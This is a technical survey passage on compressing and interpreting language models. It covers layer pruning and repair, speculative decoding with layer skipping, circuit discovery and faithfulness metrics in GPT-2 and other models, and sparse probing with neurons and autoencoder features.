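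Su and colleagues measured such interactions by dividing four left-to-right models into groups of two layers and removing every subset of up to six groups (four in the largest model), which produced about 53,000 shortened models. Outside a few critical groups, mostly near the start, removing two nearby groups raised the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects. This extra loss nearly disappeared when the groups were more than about ten layers apart. Nearby layers therefore behave as if each can partly replace the other.

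Ranking groups individually misses this and tends to remove neighbours. From four groups upwards, the best subset always had two or three separate gaps, and the best single block had a perplexity 18% to 588% higher. But separate gaps are not always safest. In Whisper, removing the best seventh layer joined smaller gaps into a run of five. *AutoPruner* (2026), which removes layers from robot-control models, reports that removing layers together changed the output less than the sum of the single-layer changes.

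### Repairing the gap changes the best choice

One method, ReplaceMe, partly compensates for removed layers without retraining. It fits a matrix that transforms the output of the last feed-forward block before the gap, so that the residual stream after the gap is as close as possible to its original values. The matrix merges into that block's existing weights, so it adds no parameters.

Su and colleagues found that this repair reverses the advice about neighbouring layers. The best subset to remove was then one block of adjacent layers, or one block and a short run elsewhere. A single matrix can approximate the joint effect of adjacent layers, but each separate gap needs its own matrix, fitted as if the rest of the model were intact. The table gives perplexities after removing 12 layers.

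| Model | Full model | Best set without repair | Same set, repaired | Block chosen by cosine, repaired | Best set with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.5 | 229.2 | 80.2 | 99.5 | 76.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 32.0 | 93.5 | 64.1 | 149.8 | 51.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.7 | 84.2 | 44.1 | 94.0 | 35.1 |

Choosing layers first and repairing them afterwards produces a worse model than repairing every candidate before comparing them. A greedy search that repairs candidates before comparing them came within 3.4% of the best perplexity in every case Su and colleagues could check.

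A model can lose an ability even when its perplexity stays low. Selecting layers to remove by the loss on Wikipedia text took out middle layers that Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B need for MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and their scores fell to between 24% and 28%, about the same as guessing. Removing a quarter of the layers by Block Influence took out deeper layers instead, and the models scored 67% and 68%.

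### Multiple choice recovers better than written reasoning

A model that writes out a solution has to get a series of steps right, so it may need layers that it doesn't need for multiple-choice questions. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) examine this in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*. They removed about 25% of the layers from four models, either by Block Influence or from the end. They then retrained the shortened models on the full model's answers to general instructions, which worked better than the answers supplied with the datasets. For Llama on one dataset, this raised multiple-choice retention from 66% to 91%.

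The table shows retention after layers were removed by Block Influence and the model was retrained on the larger dataset. The four writing tests are GSM8K, two programming tests and one news summarisation test.

| Model | Seven multiple-choice tests | Four writing tests | GSM8K alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.3% | 63.4% | 75.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 85.9% | 45.5% | 25.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 82.1% | 42.1% | 39.5% |
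| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.5% | 46.8% | 32.9% |

The gap is real but somewhat exaggerated, because guessing earns points on multiple-choice tests. A model that guessed would retain about 68% of Llama's score on WinoGrande, which has two options per question, but almost none of its score on GSM8K. The writing average also includes tasks other than reasoning, and Mistral's is low partly because the model kept only 7% of its score on summaries.

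Shrestha and colleagues then retrained the shortened models specifically for GSM8K. They adjusted all the weights using solutions generated by the full models, eight for each training problem.

| Model | Full model | Shortened | Shortened and retrained on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | Not reported | 11.3% |

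Both models scored higher than these figures on GSM8K after the general retraining, without the specialised data. Llama reached 60.1% and Mistral about 18%. Adding reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, raised a version of Mistral with seven layers removed to 28.5%. A better training recipe might recover more, and Shrestha and colleagues don't claim that full recovery is impossible, but none of their recipes came close to the original scores.

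The researchers tested arithmetic separately to find out what the models had lost, using questions such as "What is (7 + 5) − 6?". The model has to produce only a single digit, so rambling or repetition can't explain a mistake. Removing a quarter of the layers cut average accuracy to 29%, and retraining recovered only part of the loss. Llama had one of the smaller remaining gaps, scoring about 50% after retraining, compared with 60% before the layers were removed. In one written solution, a shortened model set out the right steps but calculated 32 × 6 as 364.

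They sorted the models' programming mistakes by type. Removing layer 23 alone from Qwen caused a sharp rise in unmatched brackets, such as a square bracket closed with a round one. Unmatched brackets and undefined variables remained common in models that had lost a quarter of their layers, even after retraining. One wrong bracket usually stops a program from running, even if the rest of the code is sound.

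Much longer training may not be enough either. Minitron, a public model made by removing half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, was then trained on about 94 billion tokens. After Shrestha and colleagues retrained it further, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K. They treat this result as only suggestive, because Minitron's developers removed a larger share of the layers, chose them differently and retrained the model with other data and methods. The developers also reported better results after further training that included mathematics and code.

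The choice of layers matters less when retraining follows a modest cut. Hinostroza and colleagues found that removing a random quarter of the layers was competitive after retraining, at least on multiple-choice tests. When half the layers were removed, selection by accuracy kept 42% of the full model's performance above chance, compared with 31% for cosine and 21% for random selection. Performance on narrow tasks can survive much deeper cuts. In *AutoPruner*, a robot-control model succeeded on 96.5% of attempts after losing layers 2 to 29 and being retrained. Also removing layer 30 lowered this to 85.0%.

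### Skipping layers on some inputs

A layer that one input doesn't need may be essential for another. *BUDDY* (2026) ranked the layers of Llama-2-7B by how much removing each one raised perplexity on different passages. Layer 10 ranged from least important to 26th least important, and the rankings also shifted as the text grew longer. This favours keeping all the layers in memory and choosing which to run each time.

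The simplest scheme is early exit, in which the model skips all remaining layers once it is confident enough. Other schemes place a small router at each layer to decide whether the current token should go through that layer. Since layers depend on one another, the router in *Do Dynamic Routers Need Memory?* (2026) also considers the routing decisions made at earlier layers.

Skipping a layer for individual tokens doesn't avoid all of that layer's computation. Attention heads access earlier tokens through stored keys and values, which are separate for each layer. Later tokens that use the layer will still need the skipped token's keys and values, so *vSkipper* (2026) computes them anyway. Routers can also fail to learn a useful policy. Zhang (2026) designed the router in *VALSE* to use more layers on harder inputs, but in a small prototype the correlation between difficulty and depth was −0.017,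 effectively zero.

### Drafting with a shortened model

A wrong skip normally makes the output worse. Self-speculative decoding avoids this by using the shortened model only to write a draft, which the full model then checks:

1. The model skips some of its layers and drafts the next few tokens, one after another.
2. The full model processes all the drafted tokens in a single pass.
3. It accepts them in order until it reaches one that it would not have chosen.
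4. It replaces that token with its own choice, discards the rest of the draft, and the process starts again.

If the full model always picks its most likely token, the final text is what it would have written alone. If it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, it accepts a drafted token with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the full model's probability for the token and q is the shortened model's. With a suitable correction after each rejection, the output follows the full model's probabilities exactly.

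Checking several tokens together takes much less time than writing them one by one. Let α be the chance that the full model accepts a drafted token and γ the number of tokens in each draft. Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *KnapSpec*, give the expected number of tokens per unit of time as

[(1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)] / (γ × t_draft + t_full),

where t_draft is the time to draft one token and t_full is the time for one full pass. Suppose drafting takes half as long as a full pass and each draft has four tokens. One round then takes as long as three full passes. If α is 0.8, the round produces 3.36 tokens on average, 12% more than the full model would write in that time. If a poor choice of layers lowers α to 0.5, it produces only 1.94, and generation is 35% slower than without drafting. The text is just as good in both cases.

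Cha and colleagues treat the choice of layers as a knapsack problem, where the goal is to choose the items with the highest total value that fit within a weight limit. The items are the model's attention and feed-forward blocks, which they select separately. A block's weight is its running time, and its value is how close it keeps the residual stream to the full model's, measured by cosine similarity. The weight limit is the time available for drafting.

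The best choice of blocks to skip changes as a conversation grows, because attention takes longer with more text, while a feed-forward block takes the same time for each token. If a feed-forward block takes 2 milliseconds and an attention block takes 1, skipping two feed-forward blocks saves 4 milliseconds, the same as skipping four attention blocks. Once an attention block takes 4 milliseconds, skipping one saves that much.

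Cha and colleagues' algorithm works through the blocks in order and tries both running and skipping each one. For every possible amount of time saved, it keeps only the version whose stream is closest to the full model's at that point. It then estimates the speed of each finished candidate and picks the fastest. Because it runs the blocks on the altered stream, it captures some of the interactions between blocks that scoring each block separately misses, but it can discard a version that would have recovered later. They report speedups of up to 1.47 times without any training. The method doesn't save memory, because the full model has to stay loaded to check the drafts.

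## Finding the few components behind a behaviour

A shortened model has to keep working without the removed layers. Researchers looking for a circuit keep the whole model, but they test the circuit similarly, by ablating everything outside it.

The most studied example is a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the heads the model uses to complete a sentence that names Mary once and John twice, where the right next word is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured the model's preference for "Mary" as its score for that name minus its score for "John". Over 100,000 such sentences, the preference averaged 3.56, and the model favoured the right name 99.3% of the time.

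### From paired prompts to a tested circuit

Circuit discovery usually has five steps:

1. Write pairs of prompts. Each sentence gets a partner with the same structure but without the information the task depends on. Wang and colleagues' partners use three different names, so no name repeats and no answer is right.
2. Draw the model as a graph of heads and feed-forward blocks. Because they communicate through the residual stream, a connection runs from every earlier component to every later one. A head has three inputs, two that decide which tokens it attends to and one that supplies what it copies. Counting these separately, GPT-2 small has about 32,500 connections.
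3. Score each connection by how much the preference for the right answer changes when it carries the partner prompt's activation.
4. Use the scores to select a circuit.
5. Ablate everything outside the circuit, and compare its output with the full model's on new prompts.

Wang and colleagues did steps 3 and 4 by hand, working backwards from the output. They first found three heads, the name movers, that copy a name from earlier in the sentence and raise its score. Four other heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name, and several earlier heads detect the repetition. Together, these heads find the name that appears twice, rule it out and copy the remaining one. The circuit also includes two heads that lower the score of the name they attend to, and eight backups that do the copying if the name movers fail. Ablating all three name movers reduced the preference for the right name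 by only 5%.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let m(C) be the average preference for the right answer when only circuit C runs normally, m(M) the full model's preference, and m(∅) the preference when everything is ablated. A common formula for faithfulness is

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)].

A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model on average. The score can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that lower the preference for the right answer. Wang and colleagues used a simpler version without m(∅). Their circuit's preference was 3.10 and the full model's was 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87%. If the empty circuit had a preference of 1, the formula above would give (3.10 − 1)/(3.56 − 1), or 82%.

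Researchers also average faithfulness over prompts in two ways. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, the circuit's is 4 and 0.3, and the empty circuit's is always 0. Faithfulness is 1 on the first prompt and 3 on the second, for an average of 2. Dividing the totals instead gives 4.3/4.1, or 1.05. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) argues for totals, because an extreme ratio on a prompt with a tiny effect mostly comes from dividing by a small number. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) averages the separate ratios and takes the smallest circuit whose average reaches 85%. Faithfulness scores of 85% from two studies may therefore not be comparable.

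A complete circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, including duplicates. To test this, researchers remove the same set of components K from the circuit and from the full model. The difference

|m(C without K) − m(M without K)|

should be small for every K inside the circuit. If a circuit has the name movers but not their backups, removing the name movers breaks the circuit while the full model carries on. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets K, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. Random sets and whole groups of heads produced small differences, but a greedy search found sets with differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original preference. The circuit therefore fails the hardest version of the test.

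Under the paper's definition, a circuit is minimal if each head in it becomes important once some set of the circuit's other heads is removed. Every head passed this test with an effect of at least 1% of the full model's preference, which is a low bar.

Faithfulness alone would have favoured the wrong circuit. A smaller circuit without the backup heads or the two opposing heads came within 0.1 of the full model's preference, closer than the 26-head circuit did. But it leaves out at least ten heads that the 26-head circuit includes, and it was easier to prove incomplete.

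*Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (Tsui, Ye and colleagues, 2026) defines "minimal" differently, as a sufficient set with no smaller sufficient set inside it. Its example is a server that goes down if its power supply fails, if both disks fail, or if one disk and the processor fail. All of these causes are minimal, although the power supply is the smallest. If two duplicate groups of heads can each do a task, each group is minimal under this definition, but the two together are not. The two together are minimal under Wang and colleagues' definition, because each group becomes essential once the other is gone. A search that rewards small size tends to return only the smallest group, so someone who wants to find every way the model can produce a behaviour needs a different search.

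### How the ablation value changes the result

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) measured the faithfulness of the same 26 heads with three replacements for the other heads' activations. Faithfulness was 0.96 with averages over the partner prompts, 0.64 with activations from a single partner prompt, and 0.91 with constants trained to keep the output close to the full model's.

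Averaging activations over a set of prompts preserves what the prompts share. Wang and colleagues replaced the ablated heads' activations with averages over partner prompts that had the same sentence structure, so those heads still supplied the grammar and the circuit only had to predict the next name. Replacing activations with zeros gave noisy results and would also have removed the grammar. Averaging over the original sentences would have made the test too easy, because they all repeat a name and the average would have kept that information.

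Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices involved in an ablation test, including the replacement value, the token positions and whether to ablate whole components or single connections. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared made the same choices. They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task a circuit has to perform, so a faithfulness score depends on the test as well as the circuit.

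The choice between components and connections can matter even more. Suppose a circuit contains one connection, from head A to head B. A lenient test lets A send its output to every later component, while a strict test lets it reach only B. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher under the lenient test.

### Rules for selecting connections

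ACDC, the method that Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with the full graph and removes one connection at a time, working back from the output. Let D(C) measure how far the circuit's probabilities for the next token are from the full model's. ACDC removes connection e if

D(C without e) − D(C) < τ,

where τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. Small increases add up. In Pythia-70M, a model with 1,324 connections, Bayat Makou and colleagues used a threshold of about 0.0016. ACDC removed two thirds of the connections, and D reached 0.24. The method measures real ablations of a partly reduced model, so it captures some interactions, but it needs about one run per connection.

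Ranking by integrated gradients is much faster. It uses the gradient estimate but averages the gradient over several points between the partner prompt and the original. With m points, Seth and colleagues write the score of a connection from u to v as

s = (xᵤ − x′ᵤ) · average of ∂L/∂xᵥ over the m points,

where xᵤ and x′ᵤ are the outputs of component u on the original and partner prompts, xᵥ is the input to component v, and L is the measure of task performance. The averaging helps where the gradient is flat at one end. Suppose L is the smaller of x and 1, and x is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on its partner. The true effect is 1. The gradient at x = 2 is zero, so the simple estimate is 0. At the five points 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, the gradient is 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the averaged estimate is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8.

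These scores rate each connection separately, so the highest-ranked ones may not form a connected circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer ACDC on a copying task. In models above 160 million parameters, circuits chosen by integrated gradients recovered 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%.

Learned gates are a form of continuous relaxation. Each connection e has a number lₑ, and σ(lₑ), which lies between 0 and 1, is roughly the chance that its gate is open. During training, the method adds random noise to each lₑ, opens or closes the gate accordingly, and calculates gradients as if the gate were partly open. It minimises

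loss = error in the circuit's output + λ × average of σ(lₑ),

where a larger λ gives a smaller circuit.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept the scores from integrated gradients and changed only how they selected connections. They made three changes:

- Resampling. They recalculated the scores on ten random resamples of the training prompts and kept connections whose scores were reliably positive or reliably negative. In GPT-2, 9.1% of connections changed sign across ten samples.
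- A ratio of positive scores. They reserved a minimum share of the circuit for connections that help the right answer, because ranking by absolute size can select too many that oppose it.
- Integer programming. They replaced greedy building with a solver that maximises the total score of the selected connections, subject to a limit on their number. Each component in the circuit must also have at least one selected connection in and one out.

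The resampling filter is less strict than it appears because its interval is about a third of the proper width. The interval extends 1.96 × (standard deviation across resamples) / √10 on either side of the mean score, but the standard deviation across resamples already measures the score's uncertainty and shouldn't be divided by √10.

Integer programming can find a higher-scoring set of connections than greedy building. Suppose the output can receive a connection from head A, which scores 6, or head B, which scores 4. The connection from the input to A scores 5, and the one from the input to B scores 9. With a limit of two connections, greedy building starts at the output and picks the connection from A, then the one from the input to A, for a total of 11. It misses the connection that scores 9 because it only adds connections into heads it has already chosen. Integer programming picks the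 two connections through B, which total 13.

### Results on the MIB benchmark

*MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares discovery methods on shared models and tasks. It measures faithfulness at nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the graph, and derives two scores from the resulting curve (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). The first is the average distance between the curve and 1, which is low if circuits behave like the full model. The second is the area under the curve, roughly the average faithfulness, which is high if circuits contain the components that help most. This area can rise well above 1, so the second score rewards circuits with a stronger preference for the right answer than the full model has.

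Nikankin and colleagues used the ratio and integer programming for the distance score, and resampling and integer programming for the area score. These are the results on the public test sets:

| Model and task | Distance, greedy | Distance, new method | Area, greedy | Area, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 0.0308 | 0.0294 | 2.49 | 2.51 |
| Qwen-2.5, indirect object | 0.0374 | 0.0370 | 2.27 | 2.51 |
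| Gemma-2, indirect object | 0.0658 | 0.0760 | 5.62 | 5.45 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 0.1846 | 0.1820 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| Gemma-2, multiple choice | 0.0880 | 0.0907 | 1.88 | 1.91 |
| Gemma-2, science questions | 0.0458 | 0.0451 | 1.91 | 1.89 |

The new methods improve four of the six results on each score, mostly by less than 5%. The largest gain is 11%, for the area score on Qwen-2.5. Differences in distance were also mostly small on Arad and colleagues' private test, where the entry was within 0.01 of integrated gradients in eight of nine cases. The exception was multiple choice on Llama-3.1-8B, where the entry's distance was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for integrated gradients and 0.74 for randomly chosen circuits.

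Resampling seems to be the most useful change for the area score. Used alone on the validation data, it beat greedy building in all six cases, while integer programming alone did worse than greedy building in four. But resampling can make the distance score much worse. For Qwen-2.5 on the indirect-object task, that score rose from 0.025 to 0.285. Nikankin and colleagues also found that integer programming achieved much higher total scores than greedy building, but its circuits were not much more faithful. They take this as a sign that the scores are inaccurate, in which case a better search has limited value. Another entry in the competition averaged the scores of four discovery methods and had the best or joint-best area score in all three cases it covered.

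### Several circuits that pass the same test

Although researchers often write about "the" circuit for a task, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found pairs of circuits that perform the same task with little overlap. The study used learned gates to find a circuit for the indirect-object task in GPT-2, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, compared with about 46 for random sets of the same sizes. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit scored the right name above the other name on every test prompt. On eight other sets of language and code prompts, the overlap between pairs of circuits was 5–11%, and accuracy was at least 91%.

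They then ran 20 searches on the indirect-object task. The circuits averaged 929 connections, and only 11 appeared in all 20 circuits. ACDC was more consistent but still varied. When the researchers changed only the order in which it visited heads in the same layer, its circuits averaged 353 connections, with 174 common to every run.

This is strong evidence that the discovered circuit is not unique, but weaker evidence that the model contains many independent mechanisms. If the first two circuits were independent, deleting one would leave the other working. Yet with the first circuit deleted, the model ranked the right name higher only 46% of the time, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. Either the 96 connections the two circuits share are crucial, or other connections interfere.

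The shared connections do seem to matter. The 11 that appeared in all 20 circuits were more than 90% accurate on their own. Three of them, which run from the input through the first feed-forward block and one attention head to the output, were 86.7% accurate. Chen and colleagues argue that even these three are not essential, because they found good circuits without them after splitting the sentences by the order of the names. On the unsplit task, no search that excluded all three found a circuit with more than 80% accuracy.

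The head in that chain is one of the two that Wang and colleagues found to lower the right name's score in the full model. It may succeed here because "John" appears twice and "Mary" only once. The chain gives the head names to copy but no information about where to attend, so the head would spread its attention evenly and lower the score of "John" about twice as much as that of "Mary". Neither paper tests this explanation, but if it is right, the chain passes by using a shortcut that the full model doesn't rely on.

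The strictness of the test also affects how much circuits vary. Chen and colleagues found pairs of circuits with as little as 6% overlap when they trained gates only to favour the right name. The lowest overlap rose to 34% when they trained the gates to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token. They suggest that the stricter goal retains connections that serve the model's general output rather than the task. It may also rule out shortcuts.

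Choosing the most faithful of several circuits doesn't always help. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran each discovery method 30 times per task, with 100 prompts per run. The more faithful of two circuits sometimes performed worse on new prompts, even when both came from the same method and had the same size.

### Circuits that vary with the input but share a mechanism

Different connections can carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied this with a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D … A B C and must produce D. They built four sets of sequences from words of different frequency, plus a control set that sampled words as often as they occur in the training data. They ran ACDC three times per set in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

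The circuits for rare and common words looked different, and those for rare words were larger. But connections found only with one set of words also improved accuracy on the others. In the four models above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most of the frequency sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs on words of the same frequency also produced different circuits that worked equally well. The differences between circuits therefore may not mean that the model copies rare words differently.

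A test that finds no difference might be too weak to detect one, so the researchers also trained small transformers on two separate rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and answering from memory after another. In the six models where direct ablations confirmed that the rules used different components, the same procedure detected the difference. The main result is therefore fairly convincing for this task, although the method can't detect differences between token positions or inside a single component.

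Their shared core also suggests that Chen and colleagues' low overlaps may matter less than they appear to, because counting connections gives crucial and optional ones equal weight. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs.

### One circuit that hides several mechanisms

A single faithful circuit can combine mechanisms that the model uses on different inputs. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed addition problems with questions about which object was in which box. They ranked the connections in Llama-3.1-8B by integrated gradients and kept the top 5%.

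| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit passes on both tasks, so you can't tell from its score that it contains two mechanisms. Of its connections, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit, and 2% in neither.

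The same thing could happen within one task. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks, changing details such as sentence structure or the number of people, and tested 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, a circuit found with questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

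The 43 successes may understate how often variants share a mechanism. Rai and colleagues allowed for random variation in the test prompts but not for variation between repeated searches, which Bayat Makou and colleagues found to be considerable. One-way transfer could also mean that one variant uses the other's mechanism plus something extra. The seven cases where transfer failed in both directions are better evidence of separate mechanisms.

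Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts before looking for circuits. They score every connection on each prompt separately, cluster prompts with similar scores, and find a circuit for each cluster. They treat the clusters as hypotheses about which prompts share a mechanism, then check whether the circuits transfer between clusters.

### Whether circuits reproduce the model's mistakes

A circuit that explains how a model behaves should give the same wrong answers as the model. To test this, Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-2 on 100,000 indirect-object prompts, of which it got 884 wrong. They then checked the circuits on all 884 and on 10,000 that the model got right, replacing everything outside each circuit with averages.

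| Circuit found by | Size | Faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 6,498 connections | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Learned gates | 256–268 connections | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The hand-made circuit misses 85% of the model's errors. Overall agreement would not show this, because the model is so rarely wrong that the circuit still agrees with it on about 98.8% of all prompts.

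Part of the gap may arise because errors are often close calls, which a small disturbance can flip. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with equally close correct answers, the gap disappeared in some cases. For Llama-3.1-8B on hard science questions, one circuit agreed on 46.7% of the close correct answers and 54.9% of the errors. But on the indirect-object task, the gap remained for every circuit. Giving errors half the weight during an ACDC search raised agreement on them from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

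Adding components worked better. A greedy search started from the 26 heads and added 63 of 3,574 candidate combinations of head and token position. On 26,000 new prompts, agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 points. Random additions of similar structure reached at most 41%.

The researchers then traced 137 of the recovered errors. In 107 of them, the circuit gave the right name when the added heads received information about the word "snack" instead of the original object, such as "bone". The object should not affect who receives it, so a description of the circuit that covers only names misses a cause of the model's mistakes.

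### Drawing conclusions from one circuit

Passing a faithfulness test shows only that a circuit's components are enough to produce the measured output on prompts like those tested, when activations in the rest of the model are replaced in a particular way. This can help researchers by giving them a small set of parts to study and specific hypotheses to test.

The full model may also rely on components outside the circuit identified for a behaviour. Finding nothing dangerous in that circuit doesn't rule out a dangerous computation elsewhere, because the omitted components may control the rare cases that matter most. Deleting the circuit may not remove the behaviour if backup components can take over. Two circuits with few connections in common may still compute the same thing, so showing that a model uses different mechanisms requires transfer tests as well as a comparison of connections.

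A further test of a circuit is whether it predicts what the full model will do on new inputs. In Wang and colleagues' account, GPT-2 rules out whichever name appears twice, so repeating both names should make it choose the wrong one more often. They added a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives something away. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7% on ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%. These tests used the full model with no ablation, so the researchers did not have to choose a replacement value. They admit that someone could have thought of the same sentences without knowing the circuit.

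## Selecting features and layers for a probe

Someone building a probe only needs parts of a model whose activity predicts a property, whereas circuit researchers look for the parts that carry out a behaviour. The probe builder can look for predictive parts by comparing activations on labelled examples, without any ablation. An ordinary probe reads every number in an activation, which is 2,304 per token in a small model such as Gemma-2-2B. Restricting the probe to k of these numbers makes it easier to work out what it responds to and gives it fewer ways to memorise a small training set.

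### Neurons and autoencoder features

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (*Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, 2023) used these k-sparse probes to find the neurons that predict over 100 properties of text in seven Pythia models. Some properties, such as whether a passage is in French, seemed to have a single dedicated neuron, while others were spread over several neurons. For example, three neurons in one early layer each respond to the phrase "social security" but also to many unrelated phrases. The sum of their activations separates "social security" from the other phrases almost perfectly.

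The researchers probed neurons inside the feed-forward blocks because each neuron's value passes through its own nonlinear function, which makes it more likely to have a meaning of its own. The individual numbers in the residual stream are less likely to. To find meaningful units there, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation x as a much longer list z in which most entries are zero. It then rebuilds the activation as

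x ≈ b + sum of zᵢdᵢ,

where dᵢ is a fixed direction for feature i and b is a constant. The hope is that each feature stands for one concept. Google's public autoencoders for Gemma-2-9B have between about 16,000 and 1 million features per layer, so a probe built on them has to select.

### Ranking features by difference in means

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on labelled examples and record the activations at one layer, often only for the last token.
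2. Convert the activations into autoencoder features. (For neurons, skip this step.)
3. Score each feature by |average of zᵢ over positive examples − average of zᵢ over negative examples|.
4. Keep the k features with the highest scores.
5. Fit a classifier, usually logistic regression, on those k features.

This individual score is fast to compute, but it depends on each feature's scale. Suppose one feature averages 50 on positive examples and 45 on negative ones, with a lot of overlap, while another is always 1 on positives and 0 on negatives. The first scores 5 and the second scores 1, although the second classifies every example correctly. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, acknowledge this weakness and cite an earlier finding that adjusting for scale helps when k is below 32 and is unnecessary for larger k.

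### When the top two features are near duplicates

Ranking features also ignores overlap between them. In this invented dataset of 100 positive and 100 negative examples, each feature is either active (1) or inactive (0).

| Feature | Active on positives | Active on negatives | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 10 | 0.60 |
| B | 68, all among A's 70 | The same 10 | 0.58 |
| C | 40, including 25 that A misses | 5 others | 0.35 |

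With k = 2, ranking picks A and B. A classifier that flags an example when either is active detects 70 positives and raises 10 false alarms, so its accuracy is 80%, the same as with A alone. The same rule applied to A and C detects 95 positives and raises 15 false alarms, so its accuracy is 90%.

Joint fitting with a sparsity penalty can find the better pair. It starts with all three features and chooses their weights to minimise

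prediction error + λ × sum of |wᵢ|,

where a larger λ pushes more weights to exactly zero. If the prediction error is half the average squared error and λ is 0.05, the weights are 0.43 for A, 0 for B and 0.25 for C. Once A has a weight, B has almost nothing left to explain, while C still accounts for the positives that A misses.

Researchers often rank first and apply the penalty only to a shortlist of the top k. A larger k makes ranking mistakes less harmful. A shortlist of two would drop C before fitting, but a shortlist of three would keep it, and the penalty would then remove B.

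Gurnee and colleagues offer two other methods, both of which use the difference in means only as a first filter. Adaptive thresholding fits a classifier on many neurons, keeps those with the largest weights, refits, and repeats until k remain. Optimal sparse probing uses a solver to find the provably best set of k among the neurons that pass the filter, but this is feasible only when k is small.

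As with circuits, a small set of neurons can be enough for a probe and still leave out duplicates such as B. To find them, a researcher has to remove the chosen neurons and probe again. Autoencoders can also contain features that are near duplicates. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond SAEs* that several features can converge on similar directions during a related kind of training, and they add a penalty to discourage this.

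### What restricting a probe costs

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test, using 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. The sparse probes used the 16 or 128 autoencoder features from Gemma-2-9B with the largest difference in means between positive and negative examples, and were fitted with a sparsity penalty. On almost every dataset, AUC rose with the number of features. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

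They then tested whether sparse probes would improve results when added to five ordinary methods, including logistic regression on the whole activation. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data, once with sparse probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, a sparse probe had the best validation AUC on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding sparse probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. An extra option can lower the average if it does better on the validation data than on the test data and is picked over a method that would have tested better.

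Kantamneni and colleagues found that sparse probes brought no meaningful average improvement with training sets as small as two examples, or with sets in which only 5% of examples were positive, even though sparse probes have less room to overfit. The results on Llama-3.1-8B were similar. When the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels, a sparse probe with k = 128 did no better on average than ordinary logistic regression.

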